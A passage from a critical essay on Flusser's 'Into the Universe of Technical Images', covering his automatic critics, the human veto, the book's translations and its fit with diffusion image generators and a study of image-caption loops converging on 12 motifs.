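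The net is also meant to make people immortal by preserving what they produce. People take a skin from an animal, make it into a shoe, wear it out and throw it away, and it rots back into nature (p. 108). Every object that carries information eventually decays like this. Plastic does too, but more slowly, so it piles up as waste. Flusser believes that electromagnetic storage breaks the cycle because it has no material support, giving people "memories over which nature has no power".

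His next example, that he would rather own fewer shoes to have space for his videocassettes (p. 109), contradicts him, because a videocassette is a plastic case of magnetically coated plastic tape that deteriorates within decades. Electromagnetic fields are also part of nature. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing even one bit must release a little heat, which ties information to the law of thermodynamics that Flusser hoped to escape.

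One of his own books has since provided a test of this claim. In 1987 he published *Does Writing Have a Future?* both on paper and on a floppy disk. Richtmeyer and colleagues arranged an emulation to make the disk version accessible, using software that imitates the obsolete computer. The paper version can be read without a computer. A better argument for electronic storage is that people can copy a file without loss and move it to a new carrier before the old one fails, which they cannot do with a physical object such as a shoe, but the file lasts only as long as somebody keeps copying it.

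Flusser sees that with permanent storage, people would suffocate in information instead of waste (p. 110). They would have to delete whatever was redundant, so they would need a way to tell what to keep.

### Maxwell's devil

He finds one in a thought experiment by the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell (p. 117). A channel joins a container of hot water to a container of cold water, and after a while both are lukewarm. But if the channel has a filter that lets only cold molecules leave the hot water and only hot molecules leave the cold water, the hot side gets hotter and the cold side colder. This situation is improbable, and therefore information in Flusser's sense. He calls the filter "Maxwell's devil" and regards it as an automatic critic because it selects what passes without human intervention.

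A thermometer is enough for water, but a critic of texts or pictures needs something else to measure. Flusser proposes rarity (p. 118). In German, he says, a text becomes more informative at the level of letters the more often X occurs in it, and more redundant the more often E occurs. The formula −log₂ *p* puts numbers to this. E makes up about 16.4 per cent of the letters in German texts and X about 0.034 per cent:

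- each E carries −log₂ 0.164 ≈ 2.6 bits
- each X carries −log₂ 0.00034 ≈ 11.5 bits

The critic could add up these values, do the same for words, sentences, rhythms and styles, and admit whatever scored well.

By this measure, ordinary German averages just over four bits a letter. Letters typed at random, with every key equally likely, average nearly six, so a critic that rejected Goethe would accept a chimpanzee's typing. A page of nothing but X's would score even higher, because X is rare in German. If the critic took its frequencies from the page itself, X would be certain and score zero, but random typing would then score highest, because all its letters are equally hard to predict. Counting words or sentences doesn't help, since a random string of words is rarer than almost anything a person would write. Rarity measures surprise, and noise is as surprising as anything can be. Shannon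 had said that his theory did not address meaning.

Flusser believes that a machine can calculate moral values too, once commands are translated into statements of the form "if…, then…". "Thou shalt not kill" becomes "if you kill, then you will go to prison", or whatever the consequence may be. In his own example, a person who kills ten times may go to prison for life or "get a medal for bravery" (p. 119). The translated statement records what happens to the killer but omits the moral judgment a critic would need to decide whether he deserved the medal. Krtilova's essay on computation, according to its abstract in Flusser Studies, argues that philosophy must not follow the technical logic of the programmed universe. Flusser follows it here by starting from what a machine can count and calling the rest nonsense.

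He also remarks that such critics would reverse criticism, so that "what is allowed through would be informative" (p. 121). The filter would then define information instead of finding it, and its programmers would have decided in advance what everyone else will find interesting.

### A veto over everything

People would hand over their judgment in three steps (pp. 120–121). First, they separate making from judging, so that cameras produce the pictures and people only choose among them. Next, they spread the judging across the net, and everybody judges their own images and everyone else's. Finally, they leave criticism to automatic critics and decide only how to program them. Flusser then admits that this last task will disappear too. If all the criteria are quantities, people have nothing left to decide about them, just as no argument can change the course a computer has set for a moon rocket.

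Flusser reserves one right for people, which is to say no and stop everything at any moment. Their other decisions will be unnecessary, and any they still make will have "a disturbing or dysfunctional effect". He describes the right to stop everything as freedom and compares it to suicide, where a person is free because they have the option, not because they use it (p. 122).

A veto that people hardly ever use is still defensible. Train passengers are right to want an emergency brake, though it too is dysfunctional by the standard of the timetable. But passengers can detect danger for themselves, for example by smelling smoke. People in the telematic society would learn about their situation from images that automatic critics had already selected, and they would have little practice in judging for themselves. They also couldn't refuse one bad rule without refusing everything.

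Flusser also leaves unclear who would hold the veto. If any one person can stop the net, each has a dictator's power over the rest, but if everyone must agree first, no individual has a veto. His chapter on suffering suggests the second arrangement. The veto there is a sick person's right to die, but he describes dying as "a dialogically negotiated agreement to forget", which people reach when "repairs become too expensive" (p. 148). In his summary, he writes that a death "must be decided in general dialogue" (p. 172), so the group would have a say even in a person's choice to die.

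Flusser gives people the veto because, in his view, they can step back from the whole and artificial intelligences cannot. But nine pages earlier he says that it would be meaningless to distinguish human from artificial intelligence in the production of information. If the two can't be told apart, nobody can know whether a veto came from a person or a machine.

### The terminal and the fable

In the next chapter Flusser imagines sitting at a terminal in this society (pp. 125–128). By pressing keys, he can be present at the founding of Rome or at the ovens of Auschwitz. If he doesn't accept an event, he can change it, so that Plato rather than Columbus discovers America. He builds a theory that is Catholic, Freudian and Marxist at once, blends Rheims Cathedral with Lincoln Center, and turns a tennis match into equations. But other people matter more to him than these games. Their images light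 up on his screen, and each change he makes to one answers somebody and challenges everybody. He compares the excitement to an orgasm of the brain that never subsides.

"I admit, I am horrified now," Flusser writes, and he thanks God that he will not experience this society. He tells himself to resist his horror because it is archaic, a mammal's reaction to every step away from the body. But a feeling's origin does not show that it is mistaken, and at his typewriter he had accepted a feeling as proof that he was free. The Nazis murdered his family, so he also has good reason to recoil from a machine on which Auschwitz can be edited like anything else. If the last human freedom is to say no, people will need a motive to say it, and Flusser advises them to overcome the likeliest one, horror.

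The chapter "Chamber Music" offers a gentler picture (pp. 162–163). A few musicians improvise from a score and record the result, other musicians improvise on the recording, and eventually the score disappears. The players need no conductor or audience, and they keep strictly to the rules in order to change them together. The comparison, though attractive, depends on small numbers. Nobody can listen to a whole planet the way four players listen to each other, especially when everyone plays at once, as Flusser says they will.

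In the same chapter, Flusser explains why he should not have predicted any of this. Someone who throws stones at a window harder and harder can plot how they bounce off and use the curve to predict when the glass will break, but not where a stone will go on the other side (p. 160). Flusser calls such a break a catastrophe, meaning something truly new. Since the telematic society is supposed to produce catastrophes, a forecast of it contradicts itself. He also admits that he picked the tendencies that seemed most probable, although he values the improbable throughout the book. He therefore calls the book a fable and "a critique of the present".

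That is a fair description of the terminal and the chamber musicians, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the end of history was nearly certain. In the "Summary" he reduces the book to twenty questions with short answers and warns that an overview makes the tale "banal and unbelievable" (p. 173). The overview also makes the predictions easier to check. Flusser expected people to shop from home and to spend evenings with distant friends around "an electronic round table" (p. 82), and many of them now do. He also expected images to replace letters and books. Gottlieb observes that people are using more text than ever and now type many things they would once have said on the telephone.

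## The 2011 translation and its use in theories of digital media and AI

Most English readers could not check Flusser's predictions until the 2011 translation, a quarter of a century after he made them. Andreas Müller-Pohle's press, European Photography, published the original, *Ins Universum der technischen Bilder*, in Göttingen in 1985. Sjoukje van der Meulen writes in *Between Benjamin and McLuhan* (2010) that Müller-Pohle met Flusser at a symposium in Düsseldorf in 1981 and asked him for the earlier book on photography. In his dedication to the 1985 book, Flusser writes that without Müller-Pohle he would have written it very differently or not at all.

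The University of Minnesota Press published Nancy Ann Roth's translation in 2011 as volume 32 of its Electronic Mediations series. Volume 33 was her translation of *Does Writing Have a Future?*, and Mark Poster wrote one introduction for both. Flusser's essay on photography had been available in English since 1984, which helps explain why many English readers still know him mainly as a theorist of the camera.

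### Two kinds of imagining

In her afterword (pp. 175–176), Roth explains why she needed the word "envision". Flusser uses three German verbs, *imaginieren*, *vorstellen* and *einbilden*, and any of them could defensibly be translated as "to imagine". But the book depends on the difference between a painter, who can still read the world and make a picture of it, and a person at the keys, who sees only whirling particles and has to give them a meaning. Roth says that the painter "pictures" and the person at the keys "envisions".

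Translating *einbilden* as "envision" makes the English clearer than the German, but it also makes the envisioner sound more respectable. *Einbilden* contains *Bild*, the German word for picture, so a German reader can hear the forming of a picture in it. In everyday speech the verb also means believing something that isn't so, as when a healthy person imagines an illness. "Envision" suggests neither. Roth points out that the English "imagine" has a similar hint of misapprehending reality. That hint would have suited the passage about *Così fan tutte*, where Flusser says he hallucinated an opera and means it as praise.

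Flusser also wrote the book in Portuguese. Norval Baitello Júnior, in his preface to Flusser's *O universo das imagens técnicas* (2012), reports that the main title on the typescript was *Elogio da superficialidade*, "in praise of superficiality". The Portuguese version has sixteen chapters where the English has twenty. It has no chapters called "To Suffer", "To Celebrate" or "Summary", and its first chapter covers the painter's way of seeing, which has its own chapter in English. The Portuguese version also uses no separate verb for envisioning. The chapter Roth calls "To Envision" is "Imaginar", although Flusser has already used "imaginative" for the painter.

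Flusser admits the weakness of his ladder of abstraction more openly in Portuguese. He calls it unacceptable as a general model, above all because it is linear, and says that people did not necessarily take the four steps in order. Democritus skipped one, since he already described a world of falling points when texts were only beginning to replace images. Flusser concludes that the history of culture is a dance around the concrete rather than a series of advances. This only partly answers the objection that he presents a classification as a chronology, because he ends the same paragraph by saying that people have now reached the last stage.

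### Between McLuhan and Benjamin

A year before the translation appeared, van der Meulen wrote that Germans had recognized Flusser's work since the early 1980s and often mentioned him together with Friedrich Kittler, but that hardly anyone in the United States knew it. Siegfried Zielinski, who then directed the Flusser archive in Berlin, blamed this on the shortage of translations. Van der Meulen added that Flusser's refusal to give references put off academics. She considered *Ins Universum der technischen Bilder* the most important of his books.

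She disagrees with people who call Flusser a European McLuhan. Flusser adopted much of McLuhan's account of how media replace the alphabet, but McLuhan welcomed the change, while Flusser, in her view, saw it as a serious challenge to historical consciousness and critical thinking. This brings him closer to Walter Benjamin, the German critic who argued in the 1930s that film could serve either dictators or democracy. As evidence, she quotes a 1973 letter in which Flusser proposed to a friend that they write a theory of media "against McLuhan".

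This reading suits the chapters on senders and functionaries better than the book as a whole. The letter predates the book by twelve years, and by 1985 Flusser was recommending that people weave the veil of illusion more closely. The title "In praise of superficiality" also seems at odds with a defence of historical consciousness.

Poster compares Flusser with McLuhan and the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. All three took television and popular culture seriously, while most famous theorists of their time, including Michel Foucault, Jürgen Habermas and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, ignored the media or treated them as tools of other institutions. Poster suggests that the three may matter less for their insights into electronic media than for having "paid attention to it at all". This is modest praise for an introduction, and it gives little reason to read Flusser now that the importance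 of media is widely accepted.

Poster's better reason is Flusser's account of time. If writing taught people to experience time as a line, other media may teach them to experience it differently, and a theorist can ask what sense of time each medium teaches. Poster thinks this gives Flusser an advantage over Jacques Derrida, who treated writing as the model for every medium and so has trouble telling them apart. But Poster doubts Flusser's contrast between cave paintings and photographs, and he finds some irony in Flusser's use of history to date the end of history.

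The book has also been slow to appear in other languages. Flusser Studies introduces a French translation by Pierre Rusch with the remark that the book was still missing in France, where Flusser spent the last part of his life.

### Which Flusser?

In May 2026 the same journal published a special issue on Flusser and artificial intelligence, with 29 contributions by 32 authors, many of them artists. In the *Introduction*, Marc Lenot counts 19 uses of the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1985 book. These uses are limited evidence of foresight. One of Flusser's examples is the typing chimpanzee, and a compilation of passages that use the term in Flusser Studies' *Vilém Flusser and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that they have little to do with what it means today.

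Many of these readings are based on Flusser's 1983 essay on photography, which ends by praising photographers who play against the camera. Lenot explains that the contributors to the issue's first part apply this advice to AI. Some, for instance, make image generators fail on purpose. "Flusser et l'IA générative" also mainly follows the 1983 essay, according to Flusser Studies. According to its abstract in Flusser Studies, Polona Tratnik's November 2025 essay instead ends by combining Flusser's fable about a deep-sea squid, *Vampyroteuthis infernalis*, with recent AI research on whale sounds.

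Kerinska takes the black box from the photography essay, along with the complaint that images, which should serve as maps of the world, become screens in front of it. She uses the Portuguese version of the 1985 book for the argument that technical images are surfaces built from points. She then divides technical images into three classes: photographs, computer graphics and the output of generative AI. Flusser had insisted that the photographed house and the computed aeroplane belong in the same class, but generative AI makes it more useful to separate them. An engineer can find the aeroplane's measurements in the file behind a computer graphic, but an image generator has no such file for the things it shows.

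*From Subject to Project*, a paper that sets Flusser beside Lacan, is harder to assign to either book. Lacan thought that language and unconscious desire divide people from themselves, and Flusser came to describe the human being as a "project" within technical systems. According to the abstract in Flusser Studies, both ideas undermine the belief that people are autonomous, and AI-generated images undermine it further because algorithms produce them with little human intervention. The concern in the abstract that images erode historical narrative fits the 1985 book well, but the idea of the project comes largely from Flusser's later work, which editors collected after his death as *Vom Subjekt zum Projekt*.

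The paper describes the AI-generated image as a mirror that both reflects and constructs the gaze. The comparison fits awkwardly with Flusser, who likened traditional images to mirrors and technical images to lighthouses, which project meaning outwards. He could accept that an AI picture constructs the way people look at things. The claim that it also reflects their way of looking has to rest on Lacan, or on the fact that the picture was computed from other people's pictures, which Flusser's lighthouse comparison leaves out.

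### A prime minister out of noise

It is easier to judge how well the book fits generative AI by looking at a single picture. In one experiment, researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. Stable Diffusion XL is a diffusion model, so it makes pictures by removing noise.

Its developers first had to train it. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colours consists of about 3.1 million numbers, which the software compresses into a grid of 65,536. During training, a program takes the grid of an existing picture with a caption and mixes it with random numbers:

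noisy grid = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The picture is almost intact when *a* is close to 1 and almost gone when *a* is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy grid, the caption and the level of noise, and estimates the random numbers that were mixed in. The program compares this estimate with the actual numbers and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this with a vast number of pictures.

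To make the picture of the prime minister, the software starts with a grid of random numbers. It also converts the prompt into numbers that represent the words and their context. The network estimates the noise in the grid, as if there were a picture of a prime minister underneath, and the software removes part of that noise. After a few dozen rounds there is a picture, which another network expands into pixels.

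Much of this resembles Flusser's description, since the software computes a surface out of meaningless points, more literally than a camera does. But chance has a smaller role than in his account of automation, because it mainly determines the starting grid, and every later step is a calculated correction.

The program is also hidden, and Kerinska argues that it is hidden in a new way. A photographer who did not understand the chemistry of film could look it up. The weights of a neural network do not correspond to categories that people can read, and nobody can work back from a finished picture to the training pictures behind it. Kerinska goes too far when she calls such systems fundamentally uninterpretable, because researchers can, for example, measure which words in a prompt affected which parts of the picture. But even the researchers who built a system have to discover this by experiment.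 Lenot reports that Müller-Pohle, who has used AI to make a book of robot pictures, calls these systems "super black boxes".

Flusser also said that images feed on history. The artist Achim Mohné tested this by giving an image generator the Brothers Grimm's 1812 text of "Little Red Riding Hood", one section at a time. The pictures had the soft light and gloomy forests of nineteenth-century illustrations, although Lenot explains that Mohné had used the original prose instead of the usual descriptive prompts.

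The first serious mismatch is that Flusser's engineer specifies the result in advance, whereas Stable Diffusion XL learned what a prime minister looks like from examples. This also weakens Flusser's contrast between the wooden table, which needed no theory, and the televised opera, which did. Engineers have a theory of how to remove noise but none of faces, desks or prime ministers, and in this respect they are closer to the carpenter who made the table.

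The second mismatch is that Flusser expected images to displace writing, but the picture of the prime minister began with a written sentence, and the network learned from captions. Kerinska observes that photographs depend on scientific texts about optics and chemistry, whereas a generated picture starts from ordinary language. She regards this as the culmination of Flusser's idea that technical images encode texts. That is fair to the photography essay, where she finds the idea, but it does not support the later book's forecast, because writing gains a new use if everybody has to write to make pictures.

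Baruch Gottlieb, in *Most-Historical Apparatus*, goes further and disputes that AI is posthistorical at all. He argues that it carries out linear thinking on an enormous scale, through sequential and strictly causal procedures, and that only the user's experience of it seems non-linear. The example of the prime minister supports his argument, since each round of noise removal starts from the result of the one before. Flusser could answer that he was writing about how people experience the world, and that the person who typed the prompt saw none of the rounds. Posthistory would then describe the users' experience but not the engineers' work, which is still linear.

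Ownership is the most politically important mismatch. Flusser compared society to an onion with nothing at its centre. Kerinska finds companies there, which choose the training pictures and decide what the software may show, and she concludes that a person who types a prompt is a functionary with the illusion of freedom. She makes an exception for artists who train a system on their own pictures. Running an existing model locally is a less demanding exception. Anyone with a suitable computer can download Stable Diffusion XL, and Lenot describes how the artist Lionel Bayol-Thémines runs models on his own machines to avoid the restrictions of online services. Bayol-Thémines still depends on weights that somebody else paid to compute, but he repeats carefully worded prompts until an aberrant picture appears, which makes him an envisioner in Flusser's sense.

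### Twelve motifs

Kerinska is puzzled that generated pictures can surprise anyone. She writes that they are entirely predictable for the system, and that originality is inconceivable. But, as with Flusser's cameras, a picture that is probable for the system can still be improbable for the viewer. It is harder to say whether the pictures would still surprise viewers if the system had only its own pictures to work from.

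The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation* names Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau as the researchers who tested this in a study in the journal *Patterns*. They connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA captioned it, and the caption became the next prompt. According to the abstract, which the user bikenaga posted on the forum Hacker News, they ran 700 of these chains for 100 rounds each, with varied prompts and seven randomness settings.

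All the chains converged on generic pictures, and the researchers found only 12 dominant motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. They called the result "visual elevator music". Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the prime minister's chain ended in a bland, formal room with nobody in it. In Flusser's terms, very little information was left. Recording which of the 12 motifs a chain reached takes at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, which is less than an average letter of German carries.

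PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reports that the researchers found the same pattern with other image generators and captioning models. When they extended the chains to 1,000 rounds, most had settled on a motif by about the hundredth round and kept to it. A few switched to another motif several hundred rounds later, and the researchers could not explain why.

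Hintze and his colleagues present their work as a study of machine creativity, so the comparison with Flusser is the reader's. Their experiment supports his claim that a loop with no new material from outside runs out of surprises. But Flusser's loop included viewers, who could get bored or ask for something else, and the experiment had no viewers. Each caption also discarded whatever it didn't mention, which alone would remove much of the peace deal.

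The researchers let two trained models exchange pictures and captions. They did not retrain either model on the results or measure what people make or look at, so the experiment does not support the headline claim in The News Minute that AI-induced cultural stagnation is already happening. When people write new prompts and throw away dull pictures, they add variety that the researchers deliberately excluded from the experiment.

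Hintze and his colleagues suggest that keeping people in the loop may be essential for diversity, which is close to Flusser's remedy. But Hintze attributes the motifs to the images the models were trained on. He says in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that the models learned from millions of images, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". If so, the lighthouses came from people, and people who choose the pictures they already like will keep getting lighthouses.
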